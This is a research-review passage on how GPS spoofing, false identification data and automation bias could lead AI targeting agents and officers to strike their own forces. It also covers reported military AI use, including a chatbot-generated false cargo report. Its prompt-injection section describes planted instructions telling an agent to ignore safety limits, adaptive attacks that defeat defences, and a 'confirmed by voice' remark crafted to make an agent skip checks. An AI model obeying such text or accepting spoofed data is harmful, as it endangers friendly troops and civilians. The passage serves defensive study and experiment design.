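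The filter ignored GPS height and measured height only with the altimeter, but it still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, which let the researchers force the drone downwards. A system that discards a doubtful position can therefore still be misled if it uses speed or time from the same receiver. During the trial, a safety pilot had to keep the drone from going out of control. Shepard and colleagues write that a spoofer can easily make a drone crash but cannot easily steer it precisely. Precise steering requires the spoofer's operator to know the drone's true position to within metres the whole time.

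A year later the Texas group led a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean. Bhatti and Humphreys describe in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* how a transmitter on board made the yacht appear to drift sideways, as if in a current. The captain steered to correct the drift and kept the displayed position within a corridor extending 200 metres on either side of its route, while the real ship moved steadily out of it.

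The researchers later ran the recorded data through a detector that compares GPS with the ship's compass and speed. The detector ran a test every 250 seconds, and they tried five timings for these tests. None caught the slow stage of the attack before the ship was 200 metres off course. When the drift became four times as fast, four of the five caught it before the ship was 700 metres off course. The ship's speed sensor was out of order, so the researchers had to assume a constant speed through the water. A working sensor might have helped, though they doubted that any detector using standard ship instruments could reliably catch a subtle attack in time.

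The result depends strongly on how much error the user can tolerate. Bhatti and Humphreys set their detector to give one false alarm a month and calculated the chance that the worst kind of slow attack would go undetected until the ship passed its limit. The chance was about 90 per cent for a limit of 200 metres and 67 per cent for 3 kilometres. It came close to zero only at about 7 kilometres. Ships are a hard case because currents and wind push them sideways by amounts that nobody measures directly.

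The yacht's other equipment did not make up for this. A backup GPS receiver would accept the same false signal as the main one. Radar could in principle have shown that the coastline was in the wrong place, but radar and charts often line up badly even without spoofing, so many crews do not trust the comparison. Bhatti and Humphreys write that fault detection does not carry over to deception because "outlaws are different from outliers; fraud is different from faults." A spoofed ship would also broadcast its false position to others over AIS.

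Ordinary faults can do the same damage if the system hides them. In 1995 the GPS antenna cable of the cruise liner Royal Majesty came loose, and the navigation unit switched to estimating position from compass and speed. Nobody on the bridge noticed. The ship was 31 kilometres off its track when it ran aground near Nantucket, in good part because the display looked the same as it did when GPS was working.

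### Detecting a shift that affects everyone

One proposed defence is to compare several receivers. A single transmitter normally makes every receiver in range report the same position, so two vehicles that appear to be in the same place reveal the attack. But Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025) showed in *GNSS-WASP* that several synchronised transmitters above an area could shift all the receivers in it together while keeping the distances between them. In a prototype test with two commercial receivers about 10 metres apart, the spacing was wrong by 0.97 metres on average, which is hard to distinguish from noise. In simulation, the attack moved a square formation of four receivers without detection. The attack is demanding because the transmitters need precise positions and clocks. The prototype was tested only on civil GPS.

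Tibaldo and colleagues found that longer measurement and more widely spaced receivers greatly improved the odds of detecting the attack. In *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026), a simulation study, the strength of the evidence of spoofing rose with the fourth power of the swarm's width, so a swarm 300 metres wide gave about 123 times as much evidence as one 90 metres wide. When the random error in the measured distance to each satellite was 0.3 metres, an earlier test left only a small area in which the attack could escape detection. With an error of 1 metre, versions of that test left between 1.4 and 5.5 square kilometres, while the study's new test still left almost none.

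A single drone may be able to detect the shift without any neighbours. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a monitor that smooths the differences between predicted and measured positions over time, much like the averaging in the numerical example. In simulated flights with a common autopilot, it detected a slow shared drift in all 20 runs at each of four rates, from 2 to 20 centimetres a second. This is good evidence that gradual errors do not always escape detection. However, the researchers ran the monitor on recorded data after the flights, and they had only ten runs without an attack. One of those set off a false alarm, which is twice the intended rate, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

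False alarms are especially harmful on a friendly map. Suppose a force has 200 vehicles, spoofing affects two of them, and the monitor catches both but also flags 10 per cent of the others. About 20 of the 22 alarms are then wrong. If the agent deletes every flagged position, its deconfliction check loses about 20 correctly placed friends along with the two misplaced ones. A drone with a false alarm might only abandon its mission, but deleting these positions creates the missing-friend problem described in the theory section. Keeping the flagged symbols with a wider safety limit avoids this.

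Machine learning has not solved the problem either. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) rates simple comparisons between sensors as light enough to run on small drones but weaker against slow spoofing. It describes learned detectors as promising but limited by a shortage of realistic training data, limited onboard computing power and the difficulty of testing in real flight.

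Field trials are beginning to supply such data. At Jammertest 2024, around the village of Bleik in Norway, organisers jammed and spoofed satellite signals in the open air. The spoofing was patchier than in a simulator. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025), which used phones to test a detector there, notes that blocked and weak signals left some recorded positions unaffected. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports that its receiver quickly returned to normal once the spoofing stopped, unlike the airliners that were still reporting degraded navigation over the Atlantic. Recovery evidently depends on the equipment, so an agent cannot assume that positions are sound again as soon as jamming or spoofing stops.

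Some designs try to recover the true position as well as raise an alarm. *SemperFi*, by Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, presents a GPS receiver for drones that searches for the genuine satellite signals beneath the false ones, with help from the drone's existing Kalman filter during the attack. If this worked reliably on a military vehicle, the vehicle's symbol could stay in the right place on the map, which would be better for its crew than a warning alone.

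### From a wrong position to a friendly map

The position of a friendly symbol often comes from a filter like these, so it can also be wrong while its stated accuracy is high. An AI agent that receives only the position and the stated accuracy cannot repeat the filter's check, because the vehicle does not send the differences between prediction and measurement. If each report also included how many recent measurements the filter had rejected and how far they leaned to one side of its predictions, the agent could run a test of its own.

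A car is in danger after a position error of half a metre, while a friendly symbol usually has to move by hundreds of metres to defeat a deconfliction check, which partly favours the defender. A slow drift takes time to get that far, and a motion-model check that was useless for keeping a car in its lane might well catch it. If a truck's wheels are not turning, that is good evidence that it is not moving. There is much less evidence of this kind for a ship or a drone in wind, as the yacht experiment showed.

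These trials also used civil satellite signals. A receiver that uses encrypted signals is more likely to be vulnerable when it falls back to civil ones. After Iran captured a CIA drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had spoofed its GPS. Shepard and colleagues call the claims highly questionable, but they mention other experts' conjecture that an attacker might be able to spoof a drone by jamming the military signal, if the drone then switched to the civil one.

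Unlike a single car with an attacker behind it, an armed force has units spread out, and somebody outside the spoofed area can contradict those inside. Two spoofed vehicles that measure the distance between them may find nothing wrong, but measuring the distance to a known hill or an unaffected unit would reveal the shift in their positions. Many friendly positions also come from people who read out a grid reference over the radio, and no filter checks those.

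These experiments tested only whether spoofing could produce a wrong position or push a vehicle off its path. None passed a spoofed position on to a shared map, a target list or a deconfliction check, so a success rate of 97 per cent is not an estimate of how often spoofing would lead to friendly fire.

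## Controlled experiments: people and language models given false identification data

The spoofing experiments ended with a vehicle in the wrong place. A wrong position leads to friendly fire only if the person or AI agent using it fails to notice the error. Psychologists have studied people in this role for decades, usually by giving them an automated aid that is sometimes wrong. Researchers have also given false data to language models, though mostly in office tasks and general-knowledge questions.

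### An aid that answers "friend" or "unknown"

An IFF device can be small enough to mount on a rifle. It shows "friend" when it gets a valid reply and "unknown" when it does not. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested such an aid in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). Twenty-four people did a simulated identification task with and without the aid. Its reliability varied, and the researchers told only half the participants how reliable it was.

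They measured reliance with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people can tell friends from enemies (sensitivity) from how ready they are to shoot when unsure (response bias). Suppose that each figure a soldier sees gives an impression of hostility. The impression averages 0 for friends and d′ for enemies, with a standard deviation of 1. The soldier's expected losses are lowest if they shoot whenever the impression exceeds

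x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

β = [P(friend) / P(hostile)] × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy)

Here β is the threshold Ralston used for aircraft, applied to a soldier's eyesight. Its probabilities are conditional on the aid's answer, so they depend on how often the aid fails to identify friends.

Take a soldier with a d′ of 1 and assume, for simplicity, that shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy. If nine in ten "unknown" figures are enemies, x is −1.7, and the soldier will shoot more than 95 per cent of the friends whom the aid fails to recognise. If the aid deteriorates until only half of the "unknown" figures are enemies, x should rise to 0.5, and the soldier would shoot 31 per cent of those friends. A soldier who does not know about the change will still shoot more than 95 per cent of what is now a larger number of unrecognised friends. Real rules treat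 shooting a friend as much worse, which would lower both percentages.

In the experiment, participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who did not. People who trusted the aid more also relied on it more. But participants' beliefs about its reliability did not correlate with how much they relied on it, so telling people its actual reliability may not be enough to change their behavior.

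The study was part of a Canadian military research project that ran until 2009. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three of the project's experiments on reliability and trust. He reports that users' trust in the aid was not necessarily well calibrated but still guided how they used it. In the third experiment, the display showed reliability as a graphic that visibly degraded. Participants became better at telling friends from enemies, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when reliability was part of the identification display instead of a separate one. An AI agent's map could do the same by blurring a friendly symbol as its report aged, so that an officer would see the position and its uncertainty together.

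Later work suggests that giving people information about the system helps more than trying to correct their trust in it. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback meant to calibrate participants' trust did not make their use of automated advice more accurate, and it did not add to the benefits of a more transparent aid.

All of these remedies assume that somebody knows the aid's current reliability, which jamming or an undetected fault can change.

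### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on false identification advice. It tested 9,000 adults who were not soldiers, in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds.

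In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They also told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. People who knew least about AI changed their answer in an estimated 20 per cent of rounds with AI advice, those with a moderate background in 25 per cent, and those with the most experience in 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

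These figures measure influence rather than error, because they count a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong. The participants did little better than chance in practice, getting an average of 2.65 of the five rounds right when guessing would give 2.5. Among people who had done badly in practice and had little background in AI, a change of answer was about as likely to be a mistake as an improvement. Among those with more background in AI, nearly 70 per cent of changes were improvements.

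### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
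| The same, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted for age, sex, skill and views of AI | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |

The paper's headline results of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent understate the danger of a false input because they include rounds in which the AI's advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, it led cadets into an error in about one round in 12, and members of the public in nearly one in five. The estimate for cadets is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, because they made only 20 such errors.

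Even these rates may leave out some errors that matter for friendly fire. The analysis covers as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who first mistook a friend for an enemy, and kept that answer when the AI made the same mistake, would then count as having rejected bad advice.

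The same problem affects the paper's figures for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report 45.1 per cent for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets. If about half the advice was correct, people would have rejected about 90 per cent of the correct advice. More likely, many had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to change their answer. The paper also gives inconsistent rates for how often people changed their answers. Its descriptive tables show 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, about twice the rates in its text.

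Rejecting a machine's correct identification can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute the cadets' lower error rate to military education and training with AI. The difference remained after they adjusted for practice scores, so better aircraft recognition alone probably does not explain it. But the cadets took the survey three years after the public, when far more people had used AI, and all attended one American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also lacked years of experience as officers, and a 12-minute survey does not reproduce the conditions of a night in a command post.

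The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as well-calibrated trust. This result is less reassuring than the paper suggests, because the advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random, whatever the description. Trusting a well-tested system is usually sensible, but tests with sound data show little about how the system performs once somebody spoofs its inputs. An officer who relies on the test record may then be especially easy to mislead.

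### How a real targeting decision differs

Participants in these experiments could see the aircraft, and in the easier rounds they had enough visual information to find the right answer without help. An officer who approves an artillery strike usually cannot see the target and may have only the map the agent used. The cadets' 8 per cent is therefore more relevant to a pilot who can see the target than to such an officer.

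They also gave their own answer before seeing any advice. An officer who works with an agent will often see its recommendation first, and may never form an independent opinion. Where the officer has a separate source, such as a live camera, the software could prompt the officer to identify the target before showing the agent's identification. Nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces mistaken strikes.

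The advice was wrong about half the time, an error rate no armed force would accept from its friendly map. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people followed automation's errors significantly more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People could therefore trust a map that has been right for months more than they trusted the adviser, much as Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust their system.

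The main results also combine two errors, mistaking a friend for an enemy and mistaking an enemy for a friend, although only the first leads directly to friendly fire. If people are more reluctant to switch to "enemy" than to "friend", the combined rate overstates the risk of friendly fire.

Finally, the design measures only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no warning. If a displaced friendly symbol lets a deconfliction check pass, the officer gets no alarm and has no false statement to examine, which can lead to an error of omission.

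### Planted instructions and plain false data

An AI agent built on a language model receives both its orders and its data as text, and it can confuse the two. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding an instruction in a document or web page. For example, a maintenance report might contain a line telling the agent to ignore its safety limits. A spoofed friendly position, by contrast, contains no instruction. It is an ordinary grid reference in the right format, so an agent can strike its own side while following its orders perfectly.

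Researchers have tested planted instructions extensively. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that handled e-mail, banking and travel bookings using tool data that contained planted instructions. The attacks succeeded in fewer than a quarter of cases against the best-performing agents, and adding a second program to detect attacks cut this to 8 per cent. These rates depend on how hard the attacker tries. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against planted instructions and similar manipulation, and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

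Neither result shows how often an agent would accept a false position. A detector that looks for commands will find none in a grid reference, so an agent that resists every planted instruction could still accept every spoofed coordinate.

Experiments with false facts are closer to the problem of false identification data. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou asked six leading models of the time more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, then gave them documents containing altered answers. The models replaced their own correct answer with the false one more than 60 per cent of the time. They did so less often when the false value was far from the truth, and more often when they had been unsure of their own answer.

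Both patterns are worrying for friendly positions, because the most dangerous displacements are small and plausible. A model trained on text about Olympic records can compare a false document with what it learned, but its training doesn't cover where a platoon is this morning, so it would have nothing of its own to contradict a false report. An agent might therefore accept false positions more often than the models accepted false facts, though the experiment did not measure this.

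Language models can also trust a faulty tool over their own reasoning. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave models a calculator that returned wrong results without any error message. The models often repeated the wrong results, but a warning that the tool might be unreliable helped them notice the errors. A broken interrogator would be a similar tool.

The models in these tests are several generations old, and newer ones are probably better at arithmetic and general knowledge. But Kawada and Kellis's 2026 experiments, described in the theory section, show that the tendency has not disappeared.

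### What makes a model more sceptical

A warning is the easiest remedy, but a general one has drawbacks, as the blanket instruction to ignore repeated sources did in the tests by Shao and colleagues. A general instruction to distrust friendly positions could be worse, because it would also reduce trust in the correct reports that protect friendly forces.

Specific warnings are more promising. If an agent is told that a unit's receiver last passed its spoofing test 40 minutes ago, it knows which report to doubt and can apply a wider safety limit to that unit alone.

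*ClashEval* also points to a remedy that does not depend on warnings. It compared the model's confidence in its own answer with its confidence in the answer based on the document, and improved accuracy by selecting the answer with the higher confidence. The method needs an estimate made without the suspect source. For a friendly position, the agent could base that estimate on the unit's speed and last confirmed report, although this would share the Kalman filter's weakness against slow drift.

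An attacker who has entered the network can also combine the two methods. Suppose a false position comes with the remark "location confirmed by voice". The remark gives the agent a reason to skip the one check that would reveal the error, and a detector for planted commands might miss it because it contains no command. A careful agent would accept a voice confirmation only if a separate log showed that the call had taken place.

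### Language models in simulated command

Tests of language models in military settings have mostly measured whether the models choose lawful targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had models act as agents in multi-turn simulated conflicts and measured how often they targeted civilian and dual-use objects. This tests the models' judgement, but a model with excellent judgement could still recommend a strike on a friendly vehicle if its data showed an enemy there.

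Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *WARBENCH* that existing tests systematically overestimate what models can do in realistic tactical situations, partly because they do not check how well models cope with the fog of war, the incomplete and contradictory information that commanders usually have. WARBENCH is meant to fill that gap. False friendly positions are a narrower problem, because the information may look complete and consistent.

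Anthropic reports that models are improving consistently on simulated intelligence and weapons development tasks, but this does not establish whether they are less likely to strike their own side when given false identification data. A more capable agent may notice more contradictions, but it may also take more steps based on a false assumption before anyone checks.

Models can also misidentify targets when nobody has falsified any data. In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI reported that commercial models regularly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as military targets in simulated imagery, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. A test of false friendly positions would therefore need a control condition with correct data. Otherwise, researchers could blame spoofing for errors that the model would have made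 anyway.

Among published tests with exact answers, the invented cases of Shao and colleagues appear to come closest to the task of combining evidence from several sensors. Their prompts stated how reliable each source was, but under spoofing the stated reliability would be wrong.

### The missing experiment

No public experiment appears to have given an AI agent false friendly positions and counted the resulting strikes on its own side. Armed forces or their contractors may have run one without publishing it.

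Existing figures can be multiplied to estimate how often an officer advised by an agent would strike friendly forces. This assumes that the officer has an independent view of the target, as the cadets did. If the agent accepted a false position 60 per cent of the time, and the officer followed its wrong advice 8 per cent of the time, they would hit friendly forces in about 5 per cent of cases. An officer who sees only the agent's map shares its error and might approve nearly every strike, which would put the rate close to 60 per cent.

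*Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that evaluations should cover the whole system, including the model, its data and displays, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. A model that does acceptably on a fixed test may behave very differently when people have to process thousands of its outputs under pressure.

Testing the whole system in the field is difficult. The Canadian project planned a field evaluation of its models of how soldiers identify targets, but ended it because no exercise offered enough experimental control. Bryant explains that organisers design exercises for training and are reluctant to change them for a study. He considered a large 2008 exercise in Florida, but it did not allow researchers to measure people's performance directly. The forward air controllers, who make key identification decisions,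 were exercise staff and so supplied no data.

A simulation avoids these obstacles. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) already compared the two main kinds of aid for human decision-makers. The simplest version for an AI agent would need only a text description of the situation and a few tools. The researchers could type the false position into the data, so they would not need a transmitter or have to publish a spoofing method.

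Each scenario could build on the theory section's example, in which a friendly vehicle's symbol is 800 metres away and the deconfliction limit is 500 metres. The agent can recommend a strike, hold fire or spend time on a further check, such as a radio call to the friendly unit.

| Condition | What is at the target | Friendly symbol | What a radio call would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data | Friend | At the target | The friend is at the target |
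| False position | Friend | 800 metres away | The friend is at the target |
| False position, shown twice | Friend | 800 metres away on two displays with one source | The friend is at the target |
| Missing position | Friend | None | The friend is at the target |
| Real enemy | Enemy | 800 metres away, correctly | The friend is 800 metres away |

The experiment needs a condition with a real enemy. Before the radio call, the data in this condition are identical to those in the false-position condition, so the agent cannot tell from them whether the target is a friend whose reported position is wrong or an enemy with a friend nearby. The experiment therefore has to give the agent a way to find out and measure whether the agent uses it. Without that option, the result would depend only on how often the researchers included real enemies.

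The main result would be the share of friendly vehicles struck when the identification data was false, minus the share struck when it was correct. The researchers would also have to count the enemies the agent failed to strike and measure the time it spent on checks. Otherwise an agent that never recommended a strike would get a perfect score.

A version with planted instructions would show whether defences against them also protect against false data. The friendly symbol would be in the right place, but a report would contain an order to strike the vehicle. If a defence stopped these strikes but did not reduce strikes caused by false positions, that would be direct evidence that the two problems need separate remedies. Another version could show the agent the health of each feed, such as "last passed spoofing test 40 minutes ago", to see whether it then made more radio calls.

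The experiment needs many scenarios because strikes on friends should be rare with correct data. Suppose the rate is 1 per cent with correct data and 5 per cent with a false position. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers would need about 280 different scenarios in each condition. Repeating one scenario 280 times would mostly measure how consistently the model responds to it. If the agent struck no friends in 280 false-position scenarios, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent.

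Testing people takes more time, because false positions have to be rare or the participants will learn to expect them. If one decision in 50 involved a false position, 280 false positions would require 14,000 decisions. At a minute each, that is about 233 hours, or a little over two hours for each of 100 officers. The study could compare officers using only the map, officers with the agent's recommendation, and the agent by itself. If officers with the agent struck friends as often as the agent did alone, their approval would add no protection.

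The time limit should vary too, since an officer with only seconds to decide has to rely on whether the agent made the radio call. Running the same scenarios with conventional fixed-rule software would show whether the agent's freedom to ask for more information prevents strikes on friendly forces, or whether the agent mainly accepts the same map without checking it.

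## Reports and expert analysis: AI already used in targeting

Armed forces already use AI to find and rank targets, but no public experiment has measured how often an AI agent given false friendly positions would strike its own side. Most public information about AI targeting comes from journalists citing unnamed sources, and very little of it concerns friendly forces.

### What is known and what is alleged

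The best-known American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data and intelligence for commanders. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, an analysis of attacks on military data, reports that the US military used Maven for targeting decisions in the 2026 war with Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude and that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

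The figure of a thousand is for suggested targets, not strikes, and it may include targets that people had already identified before the war. At ten minutes each, checking one day's list would take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. With three stages, that would take 500 hours for one day's list, which an armed force could manage only if it had the staff ready in advance.

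The public knows less about other operations. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes reports that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role could have been anything from translating documents to proposing targets.

A separate Congressional Research Service briefing, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, states that the Pentagon "is not publicly known" to use Claude or any other frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, within autonomous weapons. This wording does not rule out secret programmes. It also doesn't cover simpler kinds of AI inside weapons, or a frontier model that proposes targets to a person who then orders the strike. Press reports describe this last arrangement in Iran.

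Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, which is a supplier's judgement of its own product, not a published test result. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. It has also ordered a policy that would make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. One company's refusal does not determine whether a frontier model ends up in an autonomous weapon, because the Pentagon can turn to other suppliers. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* mentions a reported deal for SpaceXAI's Grok in February and a partnership with Nvidia,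 Microsoft and Amazon in May.

Russia, China and Israel are also working on similar systems, according to Homeland Security News Wire, which adds that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, covering areas such as surveillance, command and targeting. The requests show what the military wanted, but some of the systems may never have worked or been delivered.

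### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, citing anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based headquarters where the underlying intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

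The episode began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The fullest account, Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, reports that the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases. It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

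According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot the classified and open material. If the analyst supplied everything, investigators could find all the evidence behind the claim in a record of what the analyst typed or uploaded. If the software searched the databases itself, as an AI agent would, they would also need a record of what it retrieved.

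The analyst then used AI a second time, to put the conclusion into the standard intelligence report format, and sent the report out. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to board. Four sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready and military aircraft were already in the air. Business Today writes that commanders "authorised an interception", but the other accounts describe only preparations, so it is unclear whether anyone gave a final order.

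Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials took a closer look at the report, discovered that it came from a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with finding the mistake, while the other accounts refer only to officials. It is unclear what prompted the second look, which may have been a routine check or the result of one person's scepticism.

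CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Some retellings add details that CNN did not report. Homeland Security News Wire writes that the supposed nuclear components were going to Iran, but NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, an agency story, notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

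According to the sources, the chatbot made the mistake by itself, and nobody has suggested that an adversary planted false data. The danger was a confrontation with China, and no friendly positions were involved. The case is relevant to friendly fire because a machine's false identification passed through several people and set armed forces in motion.

The claim deserved suspicion because so few ships carry such cargo. As an invented example, suppose one ship in 10,000 does, and a chatbot recognises every real case but wrongly flags one innocent ship in 1,000. Among 10,000 ships, it would flag the one carrying the cargo and about ten others, so only about one warning in 11 would be correct. The same reasoning applies when an agent reports an enemy column deep inside friendly territory, where nearly all vehicles are friendly.

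The second use of AI made the mistake harder to see. A commander who received a chat transcript would have known that the claim was a chatbot's interpretation, but in the standard format it looked like any other intelligence report. An agent's guess that a silent column is hostile could reach an artillery unit in the same way. Rereading the finished report would not reveal the problem, but a list of the evidence behind each claim, and of who or what drew the conclusion, might.

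Officials also had time to check again, because boarding a ship takes hours of preparation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute. Finding the error in this case therefore gives little reassurance about decisions on incoming missiles or moving vehicles.

One source told CNN that this was not the only such error in the intelligence community, but the accounts give no number. An error rate would also be hard to calculate. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million people in the department had used its GenAI.mil service, entering tens of millions of prompts within five months. Many of those prompts must have been unrelated to intelligence, and nobody has published a breakdown.

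### The case that AI would reduce friendly fire

The best argument for using AI comes from the accident investigations. In 1994 and 2024, the people who fired did not use existing evidence that their targets were friendly. Software that read every feed might have prevented the shootdowns.

This argument is strong for 1994, when an AWACS aircraft was receiving the helicopters' replies in time for a warning. It is weaker for 2024, because several of the cruiser's feeds were faulty and software that combined them could have produced the same conclusion as the captain, with more confidence.

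Neither accident shows that the software has to be a language model. A conventional program could compare a friendly reply on one display with an unknown contact on another if the two systems were connected. An AI agent would be more useful with untidy evidence, such as a flight schedule that lists helicopters "as required". Tests would be needed to show whether it would use such evidence correctly.

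A strike on a school during the war with Iran shows that AI alone does not solve the problem of unused data. In late February 2026, a US missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. The Decoder reports an estimated 120 children killed, and Business Today reports more than 150 civilians killed. The building had once been part of an Iranian naval facility. According to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the analyst's tool was not linked to the official target database.

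So a warning went unused in a war in which, according to press reports, the US military was using AI to select targets on a large scale. The outdated entry could have misled either Maven or a person, and which of them proposed this target is a separate question. The victims were civilians, but a report of a friendly unit's new position could go unused in the same way if it weren't linked to the targeting data. The case also gives some support to the hope that AI can prevent such errors, because software with access to both databases could have detected the conflict.

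Rosen and Anderson-Samways mostly warn about such systems, but they acknowledge that the systems can process more information than human analysts can, and faster. In their imagined example, software proposes combinations of aircraft and bombs that minimise the danger to civilians and friendly forces, a calculation that depends on knowing where the friendly forces are.

### The case that AI would increase it

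One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Several veteran intelligence officials told the network that AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports quickly, and they worried that younger analysts would trust it too readily. The ship case cannot confirm the point about speed, because the accounts do not give the time between the analyst's question and the first take-off, which would be needed for a comparison with an ordinary report.

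More strikes can also lead to more friendly fire even if each one becomes safer. Suppose a force carries out 200 strikes a day and one in 1,000 hits its own side, causing one such accident every five days. If AI halves the error rate but lets the force carry out 1,000 strikes a day, there will be one accident every two days. Advocates and critics could then both be right, since errors per strike would fall while more soldiers died. A shorter war might reduce the total again, but that claim would need its own evidence.

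Software may also recognise enemy equipment better than allied equipment. Some writers call friendly fire caused by software "algorithmic fratricide". A program that learns to identify vehicles from images will do badly with types it has rarely seen, and allies may be unwilling to share images of their newest equipment. Allies also sometimes use the same types as the enemy, as the Syrian troops did in the Gulf War. The concern is plausible, but a useful test would need separate error rates for each ally's vehicles, and none appear to be public.

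There is better evidence that adversaries intend to deceive military AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese forces are learning to change how their vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data into an opponent's systems and to overwhelm those systems with noise. This evidence comes from training, so it does not show that the methods work against a real opponent. The paper describes the aim as making the enemy's AI "chase phantoms and miss the real threat", which would waste the enemy's weapons and leave Chinese forces unharmed. The enemy could fire on its own troops if a phantom appeared where they were, but the paper does not describe that as a goal.

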